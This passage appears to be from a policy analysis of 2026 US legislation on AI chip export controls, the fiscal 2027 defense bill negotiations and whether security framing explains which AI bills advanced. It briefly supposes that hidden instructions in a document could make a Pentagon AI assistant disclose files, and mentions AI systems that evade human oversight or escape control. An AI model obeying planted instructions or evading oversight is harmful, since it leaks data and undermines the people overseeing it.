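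The main risk is that an ally will resent American control over its companies' sales and cooperate less on other matters. The Dutch company ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. To reassure American toolmakers that they would not lose sales to foreign rivals, the drafters included a clause stating that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls unilaterally if allied controls don't have the same practical effect. That clause seems to conflict with the order to restrict American equipment within 240 days whether or not allies have acted.

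The committee adopted one more Baumgartner amendment by voice vote and approved the bill 36 to 8, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The same day, it voted 37 to 7 for a bill to promote exports of American AI systems and hardware.

### Rewards for reporting smugglers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would help enforce existing export limits. People who gave the government original information that led to a fine for breaking export rules could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, compares the program to one at the Securities and Exchange Commission.

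The bill would require BIS to set up a secure website for tips and to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. Informants would get updates every 30 days, confidentiality, and protection from retaliation by their employers. Fines would pay for the rewards and the program.

An employee at a server company may see false paperwork long before an inspector visits. If a $170 million shipment drew the maximum civil fine of $340 million, an informant could receive between $34 million and $102 million, but only after the government collected the fine. A shell company abroad may have no money the government can reach, so the program is more useful against an established American supplier.

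NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the 25 March smuggling case alleged an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, 600 of which contained restricted chips. The 600 items were therefore whole servers, and each may have held several chips.

Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025. A House committee approved a similar bill, H.R. 6322, by 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, a month before the Senate passed S. 1473.

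### The licenses that came to light in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Mast released licensing records on the H200 policy. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

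None of these chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The records therefore show how many chips the department was willing to allow, which was close to the 900,000 that critics had predicted under the January rule.

At the chip speed assumed in the earlier smuggling example, Tencent's 150,000 chips could together reach the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model in about 19 days. Mast released the records during a wider controversy over Nvidia, as members of both parties were pressing for chip limits in the fiscal 2027 defense bill.

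### What supporters wanted to prevent

Most sponsors emphasized military power. Mast said at the January markup that the AI OVERWATCH Act was "about the future of military warfare". He called AI chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The MATCH Act opens with the statement that AI is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". Rounds described chip smuggling as "a grave national security concern", and Warner referred in his announcement to China's plans for military and surveillance systems.

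The main argument for the GAIN AI Act was that it would protect the supply of chips to American companies, and the AI OVERWATCH Act kept that aim as another certification. Endorsing the latter bill, FDD Action (2026) wrote that American firms "should not have to wait in line" behind customers in countries of concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safety laws, emphasized American industry's lead too. MacKenzie's announcement for the group, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, compares advanced chips to a jet engine for the country's AI companies. John Moolenaar combined the economic and military arguments, calling the chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

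Baumgartner made the clearest statement about dangerous AI, during the remote-access debate. He did not want China and other adversaries to train models that "enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyber attacks, or systems that evade human oversight". These dangers are similar to those listed in the testing bills, but he gave them as one of three examples, alongside surveillance and offensive hacking tools. Outside Congress, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the limits.

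The AI OVERWATCH Act reflects the same priorities. Its certifications cover foreign military and intelligence use, supply for Americans, and the American lead in computing. None specifically addresses whether a buyer might train a model that could help a terrorist or escape human control. A private Chinese laboratory with no military ties could pose that danger, especially if it published its model for anyone to copy.

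### Would a ban speed up China's own chip industry?

Sacks argued that China would respond to a ban by building its own chip industry faster. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, which then have more money to improve their products. If Chinese AI systems ran on American chips, Washington would keep some leverage over them and American companies would keep the revenue.

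The strongest reply is that Chinese chipmakers lack production capacity, not customers. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called China's inability to make advanced chips at scale its "central bottleneck" in AI. A factory already selling everything it can make gains little at first from more orders. Higher profits could pay for new factories later, but they would need equipment that the MATCH Act is meant to keep out of China.

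Beijing's behavior also suggests that American sales would not weaken its plans to develop its own chips. It told companies not to buy H20s after Washington allowed their sale, and it reportedly required firms importing H200s to also buy domestic chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said in January 2026 that China's determination to innovate independently "will remain unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia chips.

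The reply is more convincing for the next few years than for the long run. A ban gives Chinese developers a lasting reason to write software for domestic chips, and they may not switch back if American sales resume. The first version of the AI OVERWATCH Act ordered the Director of National Intelligence to determine whether China would scale back its own chip program if it could buy American chips. But the freeze on licenses would start on enactment, so Congress would get that assessment only after the sales had stopped.

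## What has the fiscal 2027 defense bill taken in?

By 3 December 2026, the leaders negotiating the fiscal 2027 defense bill had agreed to include three of the chip bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed that day, according to Eastland. The three bills had passed the stage at which negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, but the final text of the defense bill was still unpublished and neither chamber had voted on it.

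### The route to the final negotiation

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the $1.15 trillion bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. All 12 opponents were Democrats, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Bill Huizenga drafted a House amendment that month to add his Chip Security Act to the bill, but the chip bills advanced further in the Senate.

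On 14 July, news broke that the manager's amendment to the Senate's bill, S. 4784, would include all three. *Tech* (2026), a newsletter item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators. The next day, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported Banks's announcement that his bill had been included.

The Senate bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. Also on 14 July, a motion to begin debate failed 50–46 because it needed 60 votes. Democrats voted against it because of President Trump's military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost.

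The House passed its own version on 22 July, mostly along party lines. *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* (MeriTalk) gives the vote as 219 to 206, while *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) gives it as 216 to 212. The second figure is more likely, because *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026) attributes the 216 votes in favor to 209 Republicans, six Democrats and one independent.

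*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed text with the Senate committee's on 15 October, so the full Senate had apparently not yet passed its bill. By November, however, press accounts treated the three chip bills as part of the Senate's version.

In 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators removed the act. In 2026 negotiators kept the three chip measures even though neither chamber appears to have passed a defense bill containing them. The support of leaders and committee chairs seems to have mattered more than a floor vote on a huge package.

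### What changed in the three bills

Eastland's sources said the bills had changed very little. The table compares the versions the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered with what Eastland reported about the agreement.

| Subject | House committee version | Version reported on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling the best chips to China (AI OVERWATCH) | No fixed end; officials could not change the thresholds for 24 months | At least 18 months |
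| Use of advanced chips in foreign data centers | Mainly left to a separate bill, H.R. 2683 | Limits on Chinese AI firms' access, inside AI OVERWATCH |
| Servicing of chipmaking machines in China (MATCH) | License required at advanced factories | US permission required, with no outright ban |
| Detecting diverted chips (Chip Security) | Location trackers, audits or legal attestations could count | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |

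Reports of the AI OVERWATCH Act seem to contradict each other on how long its chip ban would last. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues wrote that drafts lawmakers had circulated would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200.

The two accounts may describe different drafts, but both could also be right. The House committee's ban had no end date, yet people called it a two-year ban because officials could not change its thresholds for two years. The July manager's amendment cut that period to 18 months. If the final text works the same way, the ban would last indefinitely, but officials could allow more powerful chips after 18 months.

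The six-month difference could matter. If the 18 months began with enactment in December 2026, they would end in June 2028, leaving the Trump administration about seven months to loosen the limits before its term ended. Twenty-four months would leave it only a few weeks. The House committee's version started the clock later, when the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, so a delay in sending the strategy would leave the administration less time to loosen the limits.

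Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, revealed on 9 November that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the provisions target Chinese access to American chips in those centers. Republican Senator Dave McCormick backed the remote-access language.

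The drafts Lau and colleagues describe would ban remote access to the most advanced chips. For those chips, the ban would go further than H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, which would only allow the Commerce Department to regulate rentals. The department's interim rule of 16 November already limits Chinese firms' access to chip clusters large enough to train advanced models. A later administration could withdraw that rule without Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

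Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that, before the bill's text was final, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China because they feared tighter limits. If the law exempts existing contracts, any deals signed before it takes effect could weaken it for years.

Eastland reports one small win in the MATCH Act for toolmakers such as ASML. The new text lets their employees, with US permission, maintain restricted machines already in Chinese factories, which earlier text would have prohibited.

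The House committee's base text also relied on licenses, so the concession may only improve the chance of getting one. The effect on Chinese factories would depend heavily on who runs the Commerce Department, because officials could refuse every application or treat approval as a formality.

Eastland mentions only location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the legal attestations that the committee's Chip Security Act could accept might no longer be enough. Allowing either one leaves a gap, because inventory software can report that a chip is installed and running without proving which country it is in. The Commerce Department's rules would have to close that gap.

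A trade group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. Nvidia weakened that argument on 30 November, when it announced that its neocloud customers (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for government audits.

In November, lawmakers also circulated language from a fourth bill, the BLADE Act (S. 5252), according to Lau and colleagues, who do not describe what the bill would do. Eastland names only the other three bills in his account of the December agreement, so the BLADE Act was probably not included, though a clause from it could still appear in the final text.

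### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing denied it. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied directors, according to Lau and colleagues.

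The Times reported that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

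The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on 23 November. That was almost a year after the case went to the Justice Department and less than a month after it made headlines.

The Times also reported on 7 November that the Commerce Department had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. These approvals raised a different problem from smuggling, because tracking a chip cannot help if the government has licensed an unsuitable buyer.

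Huang answered House members' questions under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. A Business Times opinion article, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, says he conceded that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In a written statement, Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the law or supplied restricted chips to any buyer it thought would pass them on illegally. He also denied ever having thought that the Megaspeed executive was a spy. The legal standard is stricter than his denials suggest, because export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

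The case gave supporters an argument for controls outside China. A ban on direct sales to China would stop a Singapore company from buying chips only if the company had Chinese owners. Stopping other Singapore companies would depend on the tracking and remote-access provisions.

### Why the negotiators kept the text this time

The spying and smuggling controversy probably helped keep the bills in the Senate package, but it cannot explain how they got in, because the manager's amendment came three and a half months before the first Times report. Eastland notes that an administration typically lobbies for last changes during the final negotiation, and the White House had used that stage to oppose the GAIN AI Act in November 2025. A year later, asking to remove chip limits would have meant siding publicly with Nvidia during the controversy.

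Party leaders also took clearer positions. On 9 November House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised to work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access and saw "a developing consensus in Congress". Senate Majority Leader John Thune thought new limits were very likely, and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged quick action.

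The committees had less reason to object to these bills than to new proposals, because House Foreign Affairs had already approved all three by wide margins in the first four months of 2026. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, so Scott's approval was still needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that he first signaled support on 3 December.

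The White House also took a different approach. By 11 November it still had not endorsed the bills, but besides the data center provisions it had supplied technical comments on the MATCH Act. An administration that helps edit a bill can shape it without having to defend it, but has a weaker case for demanding its removal. The central ban, unlike the GAIN AI Act, also matched what Trump had already said he wanted.

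The November election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and the Business Times article argues that this gave Republican leaders a further incentive to enact their own terms first. That is plausible, but no leader quoted in these reports gave it as a reason. Democrats had an incentive to wait for a stronger bill, though they would then have needed Trump's signature on a standalone measure.

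Nvidia also had less revenue to protect in the short term. It had stopped selling H200s to China and told investors not to expect revenue from the country, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October.

### The opponents' case for a clean bill

Opponents wanted Congress to pass a "clean" defense bill, meaning one without the three chip measures. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 17 November 2026), a former congressman compares the measures to a mistake he says he helped make in 1998.

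After learning that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used that year's defense bill to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets. The rules protected American technology from China, but they also gave many other buyers a reason to stop using it. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the rules.

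The satellite comparison fits some chip measures better than others. The satellite rules affected sales to friendly countries, as the Chip Security Act would. A European or Gulf customer that dislikes tracking could look for another supplier, and an ally under pressure from the MATCH Act could try to remove American parts from its machines. The AI OVERWATCH ban is aimed at China and a few other countries, so it gives customers elsewhere less reason to avoid American chips.

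The article's strongest figure is that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, an increase of as much as 90 percent. This weakens the usual reply that Chinese manufacturers lack the factories to benefit from an American ban. But the figure doesn't measure the chips' power. Beijing was also discouraging purchases from Nvidia at the time, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth American controls caused.

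Huang told House members in December that keeping Nvidia out of China protects Huawei's home market. White House adviser David Sacks had made a similar argument. If Chinese factories can expand this quickly, the case for the sales ban depends more on the MATCH Act, and therefore on cooperation from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan.

House members debated and amended the three bills in committee, but senators had no chance to amend them in a floor debate in July, and the public still had not seen the negotiated text on 3 December. If leaders release it only days before the vote, members will have little time to check whether a phrase such as "inventory monitoring" has the effect they want. That would be a serious weakness in how Congress makes rules for a huge industry, even if the policy is sound.

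### What the bill does about AI systems themselves

Besides the chip measures, the House-passed bill contains an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program for the Defense Department. According to MeriTalk, the program would identify, track, analyze and fix problems that arise as the department develops, tests, buys, deploys and operates AI.

Without a shared reporting system, an Army office could discover that hidden instructions in a document make its AI assistant disclose files, and a Navy office using the same model might learn of the flaw only when someone exploits it. The program would also cover problems during development and testing, which the assessments in Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act leave out. Incident reports would complement those assessments, which examine a system at one time, by showing how it fails in use.

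The same House subcommittee proposed a framework to speed up the security authorization and deployment of AI models on the department's main AI platforms. Faster approval makes incident reporting more valuable, because the department would find more flaws after systems are in use. But it also makes those flaws more harmful, and incidents can be reported only after the first failure.

Neither provision would require a company to have its commercial model tested. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents involving any frontier model. The defense bill's program, by contrast, is for AI inside the Pentagon, so it would not cover an incident at a private company unless the Pentagon used the same system. As of 3 December, there was no report on whether the negotiators had kept the program.

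A senator may have tried to add a broader testing duty. The list printed after the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) shows 108 amendments to S. 4784 filed on 13 July alone, including one from Richard Blumenthal, cosponsor of the S. 2938 testing bill. The list gives only the sponsors' names, so it does not show whether his amendment concerned AI. All 108 were "ordered to lie on the table", meaning they were filed for possible use later. Nobody could call them up the next day because the Senate refused to begin debate.

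Neither MeriTalk's accounts of the House bill nor Eastland's account of the final agreement mentions compulsory testing of commercial frontier models. In September, two months after the House passed its defense bill, S. 2938's sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote. Neither chamber's text probably requires such testing, although the final bill could still include a requirement.

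The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, could add other AI provisions to the defense bill if negotiators again include it as a division. The intelligence act would be the natural place to restore the deadlines for the NSA's guidance on AI theft.

### The remaining votes

Leaders expected to release the final text in early December. If the defense bill does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the chip measures lapse with it.

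Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign the bill because he needs its defense spending and continued funding for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65 percent. He expects a bargain in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chips.

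West's argument is good but not conclusive. Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense act in December 2020, and it became law only because two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him. A similar majority might be much harder to get in 2026, because only six House Democrats supported the July bill and the Iran war has divided the parties. The chip measures may win over some Democrats, but members who oppose the war would still have to vote for a bill that funds the military fighting it.

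## Did security language decide which bills advanced?

Sponsors used security language both for bills that stalled and for bills that became law, so the language alone can't explain the outcomes. Other possible explanations are that Congress acts when a bill targets a foreign adversary, when the duties fall on the government rather than on American AI developers, or when a willing committee can put the text into the defense bill.

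The table shows where each measure stood on 4 December 2026. "Not reported" means that accounts of the measure mention no organized campaign by companies against it, though companies may still have objected in private.

| Measure | Danger named | Who must act | Named adversary the target? | Organized industry opposition | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill) | Weapons, loss of control, harm to jobs and civil liberties | AI developers | No | Not reported | Introduced |
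| S. 5061 (Warner testing bill) | Model capabilities that threaten security or public health | AI developers | No | Not reported | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | AI developers | No | Not reported | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control and other emergencies | AI developers | No | Not reported | Introduced |
| Section 6601 (from the AI security readiness bill) | Theft and sabotage of AI | NSA | Hostile states | Not reported | Enacted |
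| Sections 1512 and 1513 | Attacks on military AI | Pentagon, then its contractors | No | Not reported | Enacted |
| Section 1533 | Failures of the Pentagon's own AI | Pentagon | No | Not reported | Enacted |
| Section 1535 | AGI and other advanced AI | Pentagon | Partly | Not reported | Enacted |
| Sections 1532 and 6604 | Chinese AI software in government | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | China's DeepSeek | Not reported | Enacted |
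| COINS Act | American money building up Chinese technology | Treasury and American investors | China and others | Not reported | Enacted |
| GAIN AI Act | Chinese buyers getting scarce chips before Americans | Chip sellers | China and others | Yes | Passed by the Senate in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, then removed |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggled chips | Chip exporters | China, in practice | Yes | Carried in the pending defense bill |
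| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chips for China's military | Commerce Department and chip sellers | China and others | Yes | Carried in the pending defense bill |
| MATCH Act | China making its own advanced chips | Makers of chip equipment | China and others | Yes | Carried in the pending defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Adversaries renting chips | Commerce Department and cloud companies | China, in practice | Not reported | Passed by the House |
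| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Chip smuggling | Commerce Department | China, in practice | Not reported | Passed by the Senate |

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the fiscal 2026 defense act, restricts American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI and advanced chips, with links to China and other countries of concern. According to Kraus, it gives the Treasury clear authority over rules that began with a 2023 order by President Biden and authorizes $150 million a year for two years to run the program.

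### Bills that used security language and stalled

Warner's S. 5061 is the hardest bill to reconcile with the idea that security language makes bills advance. He announced it as a way to strengthen national security and assigned the work to the NSA, but it got no further than S. 2938, whose sponsors talked about jobs and civil liberties as well as security.

The readiness bill seems to fit the idea that security language helped bills advance better. Its House sponsor, Darin LaHood, presented it as part of the race with China, which he called "critical to future warfare capabilities" in Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*. The bill's main idea became law as Section 6601. But negotiators kept the security purpose and dropped the definition that covered autonomous and self-improving AI, so the security language at most helped to pass a narrower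 measure.

Congress can also pass an AI bill without any security argument. The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, became law after a 409–2 vote, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. But it is not a frontier AI law, and voters already understood the harm it addresses.

Legislators can also use the same security language to justify opposite votes. Republican Andy Barr told NOTUS that AI is "a national security issue, and a China issue". In January he had been one of only two committee members to vote against the AI OVERWATCH Act.

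### A foreign adversary as the target

All nine measures that target an adversary got past introduction, compared with three of the other seven. Section 1535 counts among the seven because adversaries are only one of its subjects. The pattern disappears at enactment, with three measures in each group now law. If the pending defense bill passes with its three chip measures, six of the nine will be law.

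Naming China is also too common to give a bill much of an advantage. Zhang (2026), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, counted 5,354 bills and resolutions introduced from August to December 2025, of which 365, about 7 percent, referred to China. Republicans sponsored 337 of those 365. The count covers every subject, including the donkey trade, and many of the stand-alone China measures stalled early. The table includes only chip bills that advanced far enough for people to write about them.

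The GAIN AI Act and the COINS Act both targeted China, burdened American companies, and were candidates for the same defense bill, but only the COINS Act survived. The Treasury was already running a program of investment rules, so the COINS Act wrote an existing policy into law. The GAIN AI Act would have interfered with chip sales that the White House wanted and Nvidia was lobbying to protect, and targeting an adversary was not enough to overcome their combined opposition.

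### Who has to do the work

Of the sixteen measures in the table, only the four that directly regulate American AI developers failed to get past introduction. No other feature in the table matches the bills' outcomes as closely.

Congress has bound private parties as well as the government. The COINS Act binds investors, and Section 1513 will eventually impose security rules on developers that sell to the Pentagon. The three chip bills in the pending defense package would reduce sales for Nvidia and chip equipment makers. The Remote Access Security Act would regulate cloud companies, some of which are also frontier developers.

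A light burden on companies doesn't guarantee that a bill will advance either. The Future of AI Innovation Act would not require companies to do anything, yet no committee vote on it has been reported since senators revived it in February 2026.

Partisanship may account for some of this. NOTUS classified 256 members of Congress by their attitude toward AI, based on their public statements and bills, then asked each one whether the label was right. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI and fewer than 15 percent critical, while nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed critical. The reporter calls the method subjective, and several Democrats asked for a milder label. Still, Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so a bill to restrain AI companies needed votes from a party that seemed mostly positive about AI, an obstacle that a bill to restrain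 sales to China did not face.

### A willing committee

Every enacted measure in the table became law through the defense bill. The armed services and intelligence committees have their own yearly bills, but the Senate Commerce Committee, which received S. 2938, would have to get the text into another committee's bill. Warner was better placed as vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, but that committee had reported its yearly bill two months before he introduced S. 5061.

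Security language does not explain what happened to several proposals. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the GAIN AI Act into his manager's amendment, but negotiators took it out. Although the Senate Intelligence Committee approved an NSA test bed for AI in 2025, the enacted act has no section by that name. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act passed the Senate without objection, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* does not list it in the December agreement.

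This explanation is also somewhat circular, because a committee shows its willingness by adopting the text. A willing committee looks close to necessary for this route, but that explains little about why the committee was willing.

### The White House as a rival explanation

None of the four explanations includes the President, but his administration's position better fits the cases they explain poorly. The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, which negotiators removed, and in 2026 helped edit the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts, which negotiators kept. According to Legis1, a political news and data service, the White House had recommended location checks on AI chips in July 2025, so the Chip Security Act matched its stated policy. It was skeptical of strict duties on developers, and the bills that would have imposed them did not advance.

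Industry opposition is a weaker explanation for which bills advanced. Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to strip or soften the chip limits. By December they had apparently failed, though a year earlier Nvidia had lobbied on the same side as the White House and won.

Nvidia's trade group objected to the Chip Security Act. Legis1 suggests that the bill aroused little corporate opposition, citing engagement by companies from Intel to Google and the 31 lobbying firms that registered to work on it. The trade group's objections are better evidence of where companies stood, because a registration shows interest in a bill but not which side a company is on.

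The White House's position doesn't fully explain which bills advanced either. Adviser David Sacks opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, but the committee approved it 42 to 2. An administration may also start supporting a bill because it expects to lose if it opposes it, in which case its support is partly a result of the bill's progress.

### Why sixteen cases can't settle it

The comparison covers few cases, and they are not independent. Six come from one defense act and three from a single agreement, so one decision by a few leaders could change the totals.

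The choice of cases also biases the result. A list of main bills on a topic includes sections of an act because they passed, while provisions that negotiators cut from a draft mostly go unrecorded. This makes the measures that bind only the government look more successful than they are. Most bills stall, so S. 2938 could have failed without any special defect. Zhang puts the number of bills and resolutions introduced by the end of 2025 at 17,978, while that year's session of Congress produced 72 public laws.

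The explanations also overlap. All four stalled developer bills lack both a foreign target and a committee vote, so the table can't show which of these held them back. The most useful cases are those that separate the two. Sections 1533 and 1535 show that a measure can pass without targeting an adversary, and the GAIN AI Act shows that targeting one may not be enough, even with a friendly committee chair.

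The main difficulty is that no one can compare how the same bill would fare in Congress as a security measure and as consumer protection. S. 2938 might have done worse under another description, but only slightly, because its status was still "introduced," the earliest stage.

### How members of Congress talk about AI

Research on framing partly fills that gap, but most of it measures attention rather than votes. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used keyword lists to sort the 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 through 2019. A message could match several frames. Innovation matched 417 messages, ethics matched 413, and a competition frame about the economic and security threat of losing to China matched 187, or 13 percent of the total.

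Over those three years, the competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of the AI messages, while the ethics frame grew from almost nothing to about half. So talk about China didn't crowd out talk about social harm, at least in that period.

Schiff also tested whether the public led Congress. Members posted about 22 percent more about AI in a week when public tweets on the subject rose by one standard deviation. Their posts using the competition frame rose by less than 4 percent, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. He suggests that members may look to military and foreign-policy experts on competition instead. The data end before ChatGPT's release, people who tweet about AI are not typical of the public, and the study doesn't connect the messages to any bill.

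A field experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some messages told a story about AI policy, some gave expert information, and a control version described the organization. Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Ethical and economic framings were equally effective. The experiment did not test a security framing, which would be the most relevant comparison here, and engagement with an email does not show that a legislator would vote for a bill.

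*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a qualitative study of recurring themes in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. It argues that "AI nationalism", which ties AI to American business, democracy and openness, closes off criticism of the technology. That claim is too strong for these hearings, since Richard Blumenthal took part in them and then cosponsored S. 2938, which calls for options on nationalization. A study of transcripts can show which arguments people made, but not which proposals they abandoned because of those arguments.

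### Voters seem to prefer "safety"

If sponsors chose security language to please voters, they may have misjudged what voters want. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 online survey of 1,007 likely voters. Support for federal oversight was lowest, at 59 percent, when the question was about national-security testing of the most capable models, while 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release.

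| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security testing by the government | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| Congress should address loss of control | 84% | 87% | 82% |

Security wording appealed more to Republicans than to Democrats, but even Republicans preferred safety testing by seven points. However, the items were different proposals rather than one proposal with randomly assigned wording. The loss-of-control item asked people to agree with a statement, a format that tends to produce high agreement. The margin of error is 4.2 points for the full sample and wider for each party, so the seven-point Republican gap is weak evidence by itself.

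*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Change Research's February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, found similar preferences. Respondents consistently chose rules over speed, even when the question mentioned that America could lose its lead to China.

Talking about extinction is probably no better a strategy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. S. 2938's original mix of jobs, civil liberties and weapons may therefore have suited the public better than the Senate.

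Security framing appeals to a much smaller audience: committee chairs, party leaders and the White House. No published experiment has tested it on them.

### Has Congress "securitized" AI?

Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat. In the classic theory, a speaker presents something as a danger to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and measures that would normally be unacceptable become possible. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which AI moves from ordinary policy to a subject that needs priority and sometimes urgent action. It maps how terms connect in American, European and Chinese policy texts. All three use similar words for safety and risk, but the American texts mostly treat AI as a system to optimize by market means, while the European texts treat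 it as a product to certify.

That finding matches the record in Congress. Legislators accepted that Chinese access to chips was a threat, and most of what they approved was ordinary export licensing. Few accepted that an American company's model was the same kind of threat. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model comes closest to the exceptional measures the theory describes, but its sponsors justified that power mainly by catastrophic risk rather than national security.

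### The case for the framing

Security is one of the few grounds on which the two parties still vote together to restrict the technology industry. The Chip Security Act had 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers when Legis1 counted them. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who rarely sides with Republican leaders, summed up part of the December package as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips", according to Eastland. A critic can answer that this agreement is about China. It hasn't carried over to tests of American models, and members who vote for chip limits may feel they have dealt with AI.

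Under this framing, the work also goes to existing agencies. The NSA can handle classified evidence, BIS already licenses exports, and the Energy Department has weapons scientists, so Congress doesn't have to create a new regulator. But these agencies are good at finding spies, smugglers and weapons, and they may neglect a model that behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Congress could pair them with a civilian office such as CAISI, which would add expertise but require another committee's approval.

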